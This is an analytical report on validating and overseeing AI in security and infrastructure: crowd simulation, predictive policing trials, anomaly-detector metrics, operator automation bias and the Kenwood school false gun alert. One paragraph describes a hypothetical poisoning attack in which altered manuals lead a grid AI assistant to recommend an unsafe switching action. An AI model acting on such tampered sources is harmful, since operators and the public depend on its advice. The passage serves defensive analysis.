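An agent-based simulation of a crowd can be even harder to validate, because there may be no records of events like the one it represents, such as an attack on a full stadium. Each simulated person has a walking speed, a destination and rules for avoiding others, and the program moves everyone a short distance at each step. Validation begins with simple cases. In one test from the International Maritime Organization's guidance on ship evacuation, a single simulated person walks along a 40-metre corridor at one metre per second, which should take 40 seconds.

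Modellers then compare the simulation with how real people move. They film volunteers passing through corridors and doorways, measure how walking speed falls as the crowd becomes denser, and count how many people get through a door each second. Evacuation drills test the simulation of a whole building. The modeller should tune the simulation on one drill and predict another without seeing its results, just as a detector should be tested on unseen footage.

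A simulation can match the total evacuation time and still wrongly predict the effect of changing the building. Suppose 600 people leave a hall in five minutes during a drill. Two simulations could both reproduce that time. In one, people wait two minutes before moving and then leave at 200 a minute. In the other, they move at once, but the doors let only 120 through each minute. If wider doors doubled the flow, the first simulation would predict an evacuation in three and a half minutes and the second in two and a half. To find out which is right, the modeller has to compare both with the drill on when people started to move, which exits they chose and where queues formed.

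Some of this knowledge carries over to an event nobody has seen. A door has a maximum flow whatever people's reason for leaving, so a simulation can show that a concourse can't empty in under six minutes. Knowledge of behaviour carries over less well, because people in a drill don't hide, search for their children or run away from an exit where they heard shots. Planners can run the simulation under many assumptions about such choices and look for a layout that does better under nearly all of them. This can help them decide where to put an exit, but it can't give the probability of a crush or a reliable number of casualties.

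### Designs that could give an answer

Police forces and railways can learn most about a forecast before they start to act on it. The deployer first runs a fixed version of the software in shadow mode, without acting on its forecasts, for long enough to collect a useful number of incidents. It also draws a simple hotspot map from a year of past incidents, flagging the same total area as the software. If the software doesn't catch clearly more incidents than the map, the deployer can drop the software and use the map, which costs almost nothing. The shadow run also tests calibration, or how well predicted risks match actual incident rates, before patrols can affect the results.

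If the software does better, the deployer should then test whether acting on its forecasts prevents crime. Many locations will be on both the software's map and the simple one, and patrolling those can't show which map is the better guide. The deployer should therefore concentrate on the places where the maps disagree and randomly choose which of them get extra patrols each day. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends that both groups use the same tactics and level of effort, and that researchers check whether staff follow the plan. It also suggests studying how offenders respond, since burglars who notice the patrols may move to streets that the software rates as safe.

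Such a trial would have to be large. The Los Angeles estimates imply that the software's maps reduced crime by about four percentage points more than the analysts' maps did. A trial would need at least 9,000 crimes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by comparing total crime, whereas Los Angeles had about 2,000. Several cities would have to run the same trial together, or test only the disputed locations, where the effect should be easier to see.

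After the trial, the deployer can keep checking whether the forecasts are accurate by leaving a small random share of the flagged places, perhaps one in ten, without extra patrols. Officers would still answer emergency calls there, and few forces have enough staff to patrol every flagged place anyway. This won't work for something as rare as a terrorist attack on a station, because no operator will see enough attacks to test the forecasts. A risk score for such an attack can help the operator decide which station to inspect first, but the operator should treat the score as an expert's opinion and ask for the reasons behind it.

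## What is different in the control rooms of power, water and rail?

Control rooms in power, water and rail run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. A wrong AI output there can change how machinery runs, either directly or through an operator who believes it. A false alert about a bag on a station concourse takes a guard a few minutes to check, but one in a water plant's control room can lead an operator to stop a healthy pump, and part of a town may lose pressure.

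Shutting down equipment isn't always safe. An office can unplug a computer that behaves oddly, but a grid operator who disconnects a substation as a precaution may black out a hospital. A train can at least stop, though its passengers may then have to wait in a tunnel. The deployer therefore has to decide in advance what the plant should do when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

The equipment also lasts longer than the software. A large transformer can run for 40 years, while a supplier may support one version of a model for only a few. Over the years, pumps wear, engineers replace valves and demand changes, so a model trained on normal operation in its first year is likely to become less accurate. Updating it is awkward because many plants can test a change only during a planned shutdown.

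### Which kind of AI sits where

Engineers often describe a control network with the Purdue model, which arranges it in levels from the machinery up to the head office. The table follows the examples in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

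| Level | What it contains | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Usually none, but the devices supply data for training |
| 1 | Controllers that run one machine or process | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot local anomalies |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored plant data | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
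| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models, AI agents and threat detection across office and plant data |

The level is a rough guide to how fast an error reaches the machinery. A bad classification in a level 1 controller could trip a motor before anyone sees it, whereas an engineer has to review a bad maintenance forecast at level 3 before it affects anything. But a higher level gives only weak protection. If a language model on the office network drafts a procedure with two valves in the wrong order, a technician may carry it out by hand. The EU's definition of a safety component depends on what happens if the system fails, whatever its level.

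### What the joint guidance asks for

The agencies, from seven countries, published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes. Under the second principle, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job before they buy something more complex, and many may find that it would.

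The risks it lists tend to make one another worse. As a model drifts, it produces more false alarms, which distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. Staff who have relied on the model for years may have lost the skills to run the plant without it. If nobody can explain the model's outputs, engineers take longer to work out whether the fault lies in the sensor, the software or the plant. Language models can also invent plausible information, and the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

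CISA and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, where simple simulations allow quick changes. The operator then moves to a more realistic setup with real controllers attached, and tries the system in the live plant only after that. This is sensible, but few utilities have a duplicate plant to test on, so the value of the early tests depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches the real plant. The guidance doesn't specify how many tests are enough.

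The plant should protect its data by sending it out to the AI, preferably through a one-way connection, so that the AI has no permanent route into the control network. Network diagrams and control logic need particular care because they stay useful to an attacker for years. Even momentary readings, such as pressure, can persist in a model trained on them.

Some suppliers now build AI into OT devices, and a buyer may not know that it is there. The contract should therefore require the supplier to:

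- disclose AI features and where the models run
- say whether it will train models on the plant's data
- let the operator switch AI features off
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action

The buyer should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, because staff may need it most during an outage that cuts the connection.

For monitoring, the guidance recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity that investigators can distinguish from those of human users and other machines. Operators should know how often the system is wrong and compare its false positives with the base rate of real events. The guidance gives the example of a statistical check for outliers in a maintenance model's output. This check would catch a sudden prediction of 400 hours of downtime, but it could easily miss a model that was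 wrong by a plausible amount every week.

Each operator should set performance thresholds for the AI and return the plant to conventional automation or manual control if the AI falls below them. The operator's emergency plans should also cover ways the AI could fail.

The guidance leaves nearly all the numbers to the deployer, and its one worked example shows how easily a deployer can choose the wrong ones. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It requires false alarms to be "rare" but sets no target for the share of failures the system must catch. The only stated risk of a wrong prediction is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually be worse, especially if the generator supplies a pumping station. An operator who copied the example could approve a system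 that misses many failures.

It also leaves open whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT and notes that international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

A planned NIST profile may fill some of these gaps. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to infrastructure. The profile is meant to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and systems that lose performance gradually while warning their supervisors. The April 2026 paper is a two-page concept note published for comment, so operators cannot test their systems against it.

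The power industry has a more practical project, SAFERai.power, described in T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. The research institute EPRI leads the project, and its founding members include the North American grid reliability body NERC and the grid operators MISO and PJM. The group plans an open-source assessment toolkit and templates in which both suppliers and utilities document a system's risks. The templates could become the basis of an assurance case if utilities fill them with results from their own sites.

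### How researchers test anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector for a plant usually learns from recordings of normal operation. It predicts or reconstructs each new set of readings and sends an alert if its error, called the anomaly score, is above the alert threshold. This method suits plants because normal operation is repetitive and there are few recorded attacks to learn from.

Researchers often test such detectors on recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, a small plant with six treatment stages. It produces about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). The main dataset contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. *SRLR* (2025) reports that attacks make up about 12% of the test readings.

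Operators of a real plant hope to see far fewer attacked readings than this dataset contains. A detector that flags 90% of attacked readings and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones would have a precision of 93% on this dataset, but 1% in a plant under attack for one hour a year.

*PhaseNet++* (2026) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on validation data, which avoids tuning the detector on the attacks it has to find. If the validation data resemble ordinary operation, about one normal time window in a hundred will exceed the threshold. A plant that checked one window a minute would have about 14 false detections a day, though adjacent detections might merge into a single alert.

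Recall is also uncertain, because the dataset contains only a few dozen attacks. *PhaseNet++* counts 36 and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* counts 41. By the 3/n rule, even a detector that caught all 36 could miss about 8% of similar attacks. A real attacker would also look for an attack unlike those in the dataset.

### How one lucky hit became a full detection

A more basic problem is that, for years, many researchers applied a rule called point adjustment before calculating the precision and recall they published. If the detector flags any reading within an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) traces the rule to Xu and colleagues in 2018.

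In a hypothetical series of 1,000 readings, taken once a minute, an attack lasts 100 minutes. A useless detector flags ten readings at random, and one falls within the attack. F1 is the F score described earlier with α set to 1, which weights precision and recall equally.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack readings counted as detected | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False positives | 9 | 9 |
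| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Ten random flags would hit the attack at least once about two times in three.

The rule has a reasonable motive. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that a detector in a power or water plant needs to notice the anomaly, and that how many times its score crosses the threshold matters little. An operator who gets one alert can look into it and find the rest of the attack. But in the example, the rule counts that one alert as 100 correct detections, while each false alert still counts once. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests calculating precision before the adjustment. Precision would then stay at 10% and F1 would be 0.18, which fairly reflects nine false alerts and one correct one.

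Long attacks make the distortion worse. SWaT's attacks last about 1,300 to 1,500 readings on average. If they were all 1,500 readings long, a detector that flagged one reading in 500 at random would hit about 95% of the attacks, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.97.

*Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) recounts a 2022 study in which Kim and colleagues assigned random anomaly scores to the data in standard benchmarks. With point adjustment, the random scores beat the leading published detectors on most datasets, although they did worst without it. A high adjusted score therefore can't show that a detector works.

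An adjusted score doesn't show that a detector is useless, either. *SRLR* reports adjusted and unadjusted F1 scores for detecting attacks on load frequency control, which keeps a power grid's frequency steady. The adjustment raised one detector's score only from 0.992 to 0.994 and a much weaker one's from 0.34 to 0.35. A buyer should ask for the unadjusted score.

### What recent benchmarks do instead

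Some papers, such as *PhaseNet++*, drop the adjustment. Others apply it only if the detector flags at least K% of the attack. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) varies K from 0 to 100 and combines the results, so that no single choice of K decides the outcome. It also reports the unadjusted and fully adjusted scores. The combined score gives little credit for a lucky hit, but it also penalises a detector that sends only one prompt alert per attack, which a control room might prefer.

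In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random detectors can still score misleadingly well on the newer measures. They rarely could in a single attempt, but the results changed when Lyu kept the best score from several attempts, as a researcher might do with different random starting points. On one popular measure, which gives credit for flags close to an anomaly, the best of three attempts came within 10% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the 250 recordings. The best of 41 attempts did so on 98% of them. On measures that combine precision and recall across all thresholds, even the best of 41 attempts came that close on only about 8% of recordings, because a random detector's precision stays near the base rate even in its best attempt. None of Lyu's six benchmarks came from a water or power plant, but a random detector's precision should stay near the base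 rate there too.

Detector rankings can also change with the metric, the tuning and the way researchers split the data, according to evidence cited in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). A claim that a detector is "best on SWaT" is therefore incomplete unless the supplier gives all three.

A control room still needs to know recall and the number of false alerts a week, but only alerts that arrive in time should count towards recall. *Navigating the Metric Maze* describes a version of point adjustment that counts a detection only if it comes within a set number of time steps after the attack starts. A plant can work out that limit from its own equipment. If a tank would overflow 40 minutes after someone tampered with its level sensor, and staff need 15 minutes to respond, an alert more than 25 minutes after the tampering should count as a miss.

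### AI that advises network controllers

Some systems recommend actions as well as raising alerts. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects machine learning to give its staff real-time recommendations that help them make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, finished a study of AI in network operation in 2024. It is hard to show that AI recommendations improve operators' decisions. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that no standard test existed and proposed experiments with progressively harder tasks, which would also test whether operators rely too much on the assistant or lose skill.

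AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, is working on this problem for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It uses simulators in which an AI has to stop power lines from overloading, reschedule trains or keep aircraft apart. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) draws on earlier work in all three fields, including two competitions that used such simulators.

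In the rail competition, Flatland 2020, entrants had to get as many trains as possible to their stations as quickly as possible, despite breakdowns. The best entries used conventional planning methods and beat those that had learned by trial and error. Learned methods may do better now, but tests of AI advice for a railway should still include a conventional planner for comparison, as the joint guidance's question about established technology implies.

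The power competition, *Learning to run a power network with trust*, tested whether an AI could recognise situations it might not handle well. The AI ran a simulated grid and could warn an operator when it had little confidence in its next actions. Each warning used up some of a limited attention budget, so an AI that warned constantly would run out. Few tests of detectors score the ability to recognise such situations, though it is useful to score. The software represented the operator only as a number, so the competition couldn't show how a tired person on a night shift would respond to a warning.

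Air traffic control has an advantage here because regulators already define what a trainee controller must be able to do. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests AI agents with a regulated assessment framework, so the AI's developers don't set the pass mark. However, examiners can judge a human trainee on a limited set of exercises partly because they can assume ordinary human judgement in situations the exam leaves out. They can't assume that of software, so an AI would need to be tested on many more scenarios, including unusual ones. Testing the AI alone also can't show how well a controller works with its advice. To measure that, a deployer could give the same simulated emergencies to crews with and without the AI and compare the number of overloaded lines or delayed trains.

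Even an AI assistant that does well in such trials could fail if someone tampers with what it reads. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that consults manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices to help run an electricity grid. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. An operator under pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The attack works even if the assistant has no access to the controls. Letting the assistant read only approved documents and recording who changed them can reduce the risk, but some bad advice will still get through.

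### Safeguards that don't depend on the model

Protection against bad AI advice is most dependable when it works the same way with or without the AI. Many industrial plants have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controller, that closes a valve or stops a machine when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Protective relays do a similar job on power lines. On railways, interlocking blocks conflicting routes, so if an AI proposes sending two trains towards each other, the result should be a short delay rather than a collision.

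Safety systems have to be independent of the AI. Suppose the AI's advice leads staff into a dangerous action once a year, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. An accident would then happen about once a century. But if one in ten of the AI's mistakes comes from a faulty pressure sensor that the safety system also uses, the safety system can't catch those mistakes, and an accident would happen about once every nine years. Independence also has to include network access. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and an AI tool with permission to change such controllers would give attackers another way in.

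The next safeguard is a limit on set-points, the target values for controllers. In February 2021, the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, rose from 100 parts per million to 11,100 at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. An operator noticed and changed it back. Officials first blamed a hacker, but later accounts suggested that an employee may have raised it by mistake. A controller that rejected any value above 200, for example, would have blocked the change in either case, and would also block it if it came from an AI.

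Besides a maximum and minimum, some processes need a limit on how fast a value can change, and some need rules about combinations of settings. For example, running a pump at full speed can be safe with a valve open but destructive with it closed. The joint guidance suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from set-points to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Adding anomaly detection while keeping the fixed limits would be safer. An engineer can test a fixed limit in a minute, whereas a detector's false-alert rate and recall take months to measure and can drift. Two suppliers of anomaly detection, Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the guidance, though there is no evidence that they proposed this change.

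The AI's permissions also need limits. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the system has narrow permissions, can't reach unrelated equipment and needs human approval for risky steps. They also recommend that staff be able to reverse what it does. These limits matter more once an AI agent has authority to act. Staff can reclose a breaker, but some actions can't be reversed. For example, staff can't recall untreated water that has already reached people's taps.

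If all this fails, staff have to run the plant without the AI. An untested fallback may not work, so the deployer should switch the AI off on a quiet day and record how long staff take to regain full control, what information they lack and whether any other software stops working. A maintenance-planning tool or alarm display may depend on the AI's output without anyone knowing. After that, regular drills help staff keep their manual skills.

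The deployer should also repeat the exercise with the smallest crew normally on shift. If a utility has used AI to cut its night shift from four operators to two, and manual operation takes four, it has no fallback at night.

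## Can human supervisors catch the system's errors?

Supervisors catch some errors far more reliably than others. They have to reject false alerts, notice events the system missed, and stop the system when it isn't working properly. To reject a false alert, they need a clear image, video of the moments around it, and an idea of what normally happens at that spot. To notice a missed event, they need a source that doesn't depend on the system, such as the other camera feeds or a colleague's radio call. To stop a malfunctioning system, they need a control that shuts it off and a way to see how its behaviour has changed, for example that one camera has sent 40 alerts since lunch.

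Many products give staff a screen that changes only when the system raises an alert, so it does not show events the system missed. If a detector misses a person on the track, the supervisor's screen looks the same as it would if the track were empty.

*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), the official evaluation of France's video analytics trial around the 2024 Olympics, explains that finding missed events requires people to watch all the feeds and compare what they see with the alerts. The organisations in the trial rarely did this. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. At one Paralympic venue, the software flagged two police patrols that had entered a restricted zone, but nobody checked whether it had missed any others until the evaluators asked. The check was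 easy because the police knew where their patrols had been, and it showed that the software had missed none.

The French staff also couldn't pause the analysis on a single camera without going through an administrator, so a supervisor who got repeated alerts about the same maintenance crew had to dismiss each one.

### Watching for things that rarely happen

People are bad at watching cameras for events the system has missed. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed targets, had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial. They had to press a key when it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch. A control room is less monotonous than Mackworth's dial, so the decline there may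 be smaller.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who rarely found anything gave up searching sooner.

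Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses came from people pressing "no" out of habit. When participants could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group replied with experiments in which people still missed rare targets that were harder to recognise, even when they could correct their answers.

Better evidence comes from people doing their normal jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

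Supervisors who only review alerts face the same problem if nearly all the alerts are false. If a gun detector has a recall of 90% and a reviewer wrongly cancels 30% of the real alerts, together they catch 63% of the guns. The loss may be smaller in practice, because an alert shows the reviewer where to look, whereas Wolfe's volunteers had to search the whole image. But if reviewers cancel any real alerts, the deployer's recall will be lower than the supplier's figure.

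### Too little trust and too much

Repeated false alerts can lead staff to ignore the system. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so those with the least reliable alarm ignored most of its warnings, including genuine ones. The Comité d'évaluation likewise warns that too many false alerts make operators lose trust in the system.

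False alarms don't always make supervisors ignore genuine warnings or respond to them more slowly. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision warnings at US air traffic control centres, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings overall, but there was no sign that they ignored genuine ones or responded more slowly. They had often started to separate the aircraft before the warning sounded, because they could see both on radar. Staff who see nothing until an alert arrives can't do this, so the result probably doesn't apply to them.

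People can also trust a system too much, which researchers call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

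Expertise helps people catch a system's errors, but even experts miss many of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Recent experiments with newer AI have had similar results. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had training in AI. Doctors scored 73% on diagnosis when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases, compared with 85% for those who saw advice without the errors.

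Relying on AI may also weaken the skill needed to notice what it misses. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The patients and workload may have differed between the two periods, so the study can't prove that AI caused the fall.

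The largest recent experiment tested whether people would correct an unfair AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

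That experiment's result matters for security because bias rarely shows in a single case, although nobody in the experiment had to decide about a gun in seconds. Staff who review a gun alert can tell whether the object is a gun, but they can't tell from one image whether the system sends more false alerts about Black pupils than white ones. Finding such a difference requires counting the errors for each group, even when reviewers have been told to watch for bias.

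### How a cancelled alert led to an armed response

The false gun alert at Kenwood High School in October 2025 had more human review than most security alerts get. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the state inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district needed the police, though some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

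The first person to look at the Kenwood image worked for Omnilert and let it through. According to *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesman told The Banner that the object closely resembled a gun, so staff "verified" it and sent it on. This was partly company policy, as Omnilert says it sends on anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. The word "verified" is misleading if it means only that an object could be a gun.

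According to Baltimore County Public Schools, the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police officer who liaises with the district reviewed the alert next. They concluded there was no threat and cancelled the alert within two minutes. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the police search, but the official timeline puts it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

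These reviewers resisted automation bias under pressure. The software had given the object a 90% probability of being a gun, according to the lawsuit four students filed in November 2026. If such scores were calibrated, about nine in ten alerts with that score would show real guns, which is hard to reconcile with the district's record. Reviewers are better off without such a percentage unless the supplier can show that it is accurate at their site.

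The response went ahead because the principal missed the cancellation and acted on the original alert. In the account quoted by The Baltimore Banner, the principal tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyer describes the same call as overriding the cancellation. That would be a different failure, because a clearer display helps people notice a cancellation but doesn't stop them from overriding it.

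The district's rules were also weak. A district spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, then said that principals were expected to deal directly with the central security office. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general found that the district loses control of alert notifications once police become involved. The district's procedures also allowed staff to pass a cancelled alert to police as a possible live threat. A police officer had helped to cancel the alert, but other officers still responded to it.

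Body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students. The complaint alleges that the school's police officer had forwarded the image and that the responding officers didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* and WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the responding officers were the last people who could have caught the error, and they had the image but no routine that made them check it.

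Too many alerts probably weren't the problem. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day, which is about one every two weeks for each of its 165 schools. The average school would go nearly four years or longer between alerts that needed the police. The central office judges alerts every day and a principal rarely does, which is a good reason to keep the decision in the central office. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

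### Whether human oversight excuses a flawed system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can make things worse, because they give legitimacy to systems that governments shouldn't use by letting officials point to a human in the process. They also shift blame from the agency and the supplier to the employee who failed to catch the error.

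CBS News reported that the Baltimore County superintendent and Omnilert both defended the system by pointing to the human review.

A small case in France shows how responsibility can shift to the employee even when the system works. A software alert led an SNCF operator to spot someone in a railway tunnel, and security staff issued a penalty. The official record names the operator but not the software, on the grounds that a human had established the offence by looking at the live image. That legal rule is sensible, but if the operator had been wrong, the record would have shown the human error and not the alert that prompted it.

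Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify that decision and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

The main reply is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly, which they can avoid. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a supervisor needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. In practice, this means staff need time to check the system's output, the authority to reject it and feedback on whether they were right.

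Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at a child welfare hotline used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the software showed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could consult the county's records, so they had other information to judge the score against. They could also override most recommendations, in some cases with a supervisor's approval.

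The Allegheny result shows that Green's conclusion is too broad if it means that people can't correct algorithms at all. But his remedy still applies, because not every system has the conditions that made oversight work in Allegheny. A buyer can't assume those conditions exist in a control room where one person has ten seconds and one image. The EU's AI Act won't fill this gap, but a deployer could meet Green's test by giving its supervisors alerts whose correct answers it already knows and measuring how many errors they catch.

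### Should an alert show its reasons?

The software in the French trial didn't show staff what had triggered an alert. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, wanted the cause marked on the image. SNCF preferred its staff to judge the scene unprompted.

Marking the object that the software has flagged, as RATP prefers, would save time. Without a mark, a supervisor looking at a crowded concourse may need several seconds to find a flagged bag, and may reject a correct alert if they can't find it. But marks can narrow attention. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes as they searched images for a target, some with a computer aid that marked 75% of the targets. When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall but missed more of the unmarked targets than people without the aid. They also examined less of the image.

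Experiments in which people form their own view first give some support to SNCF's preference. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by making them reach their own decision before seeing the advice. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice came only with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, which matters if staff have to use one a hundred times a week.

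The choice should depend on what the supervisor has to decide. If the software reports an abandoned bag, marking its position saves time and does little to suggest the answer. If it reports a gun, a label that reads "gun, 90%" states the judgement the supervisor is there to make. A reasonable compromise is to outline the object without naming it, show the seconds of video before and after, and reveal the software's label once the supervisor has answered. None of these experiments took place in a security control room, so a deployer should try each display on a random half of its test alerts and compare supervisors' speed and errors.

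### Rules for the control room

The alert rate determines whether anyone is free to look. If alerts arrive at random, the chance that a new one finds the supervisor still busy with an earlier one is

alerts per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60

If each alert takes two minutes, one in five has to wait when six arrive an hour, compared with about one in 30 when only one does. A daily average doesn't show the peaks, so the deployer should set its limit for the busiest hour.

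Cutting duplicate alerts is a better first step than raising the alert threshold, which would miss real events. The Comité d'évaluation suggests a minimum interval between alerts about the same thing, but warns that a long interval can hide a new event. Urgent alerts also need their own queue, so that an alert about a person on the track isn't delayed by alerts about suitcases. The supervisor should be able to pause a camera that produces too many alerts, and the system should automatically notify whoever has to patrol that area in the meantime.

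Reviewing alerts can't reveal events the system missed, so someone needs separate time to look for them. Each watching session should last less than half an hour, given Mackworth's results. Staged tests are still the best option for rare events, as they are in shadow running. Radio calls and passenger complaints can also reveal some of the real misses.

The time allowed for a decision should depend on what the response could do to an innocent person. A deployer can send a guard to look at a bag immediately, but sending armed police is a harder decision. The Kenwood review took two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If police had set off at the first alert and taken as long, there would still have been about four minutes to recall them after the alert was cancelled. A deployer with a reliable way to recall officers can therefore send them immediately,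 which could save lives in a real shooting. Without one, it has to choose between waiting two minutes for a review and risking that armed police confront an innocent person, as they did at Kenwood.

Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose that ten of 1,000 alerts are real, and that each reviewer, working independently, cancels 10% of the real alerts and passes 10% of the false ones.

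| Who must approve the response | Real alerts passed, out of 10 | False alerts passed, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 9 | 99 |
| Both of two reviewers | about 8 | about 10 |
| Either of two reviewers | nearly 10 | about 188 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree suits an armed response if a less forceful one, such as a call to staff at the scene, is already under way. Letting either reviewer approve suits a response that does little harm. The figures assume that the reviewers don't know each other's answers or make the same mistakes. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice, so a second reviewer looking at the same screen may add little.

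Cancellations need to be designed as carefully as alerts. At Kenwood, the cancellation was a separate text message that competed with a video for recipients' attention. The word "cancelled" should instead cover the image wherever someone opens it, and each recipient who could call the police should have to acknowledge the cancellation. A screenshot taken earlier would not show the change, so the police dispatcher also needs to see the alert's current status and check it before sending anyone. If officers are already on their way, the dispatcher should recall them by radio and wait for each car to confirm.

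Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", according to WMAR-2 News. That would be dangerous as an absolute rule, because reviewers sometimes cancel real alerts, and a principal on site may see something that the camera didn't. Staff who disagree with a cancellation need a direct line to the reviewer responsible, who can reopen the alert and tell the police what is known and what is still in doubt. If there is immediate danger, staff should call the police themselves and say what they have seen, not what the software reported.

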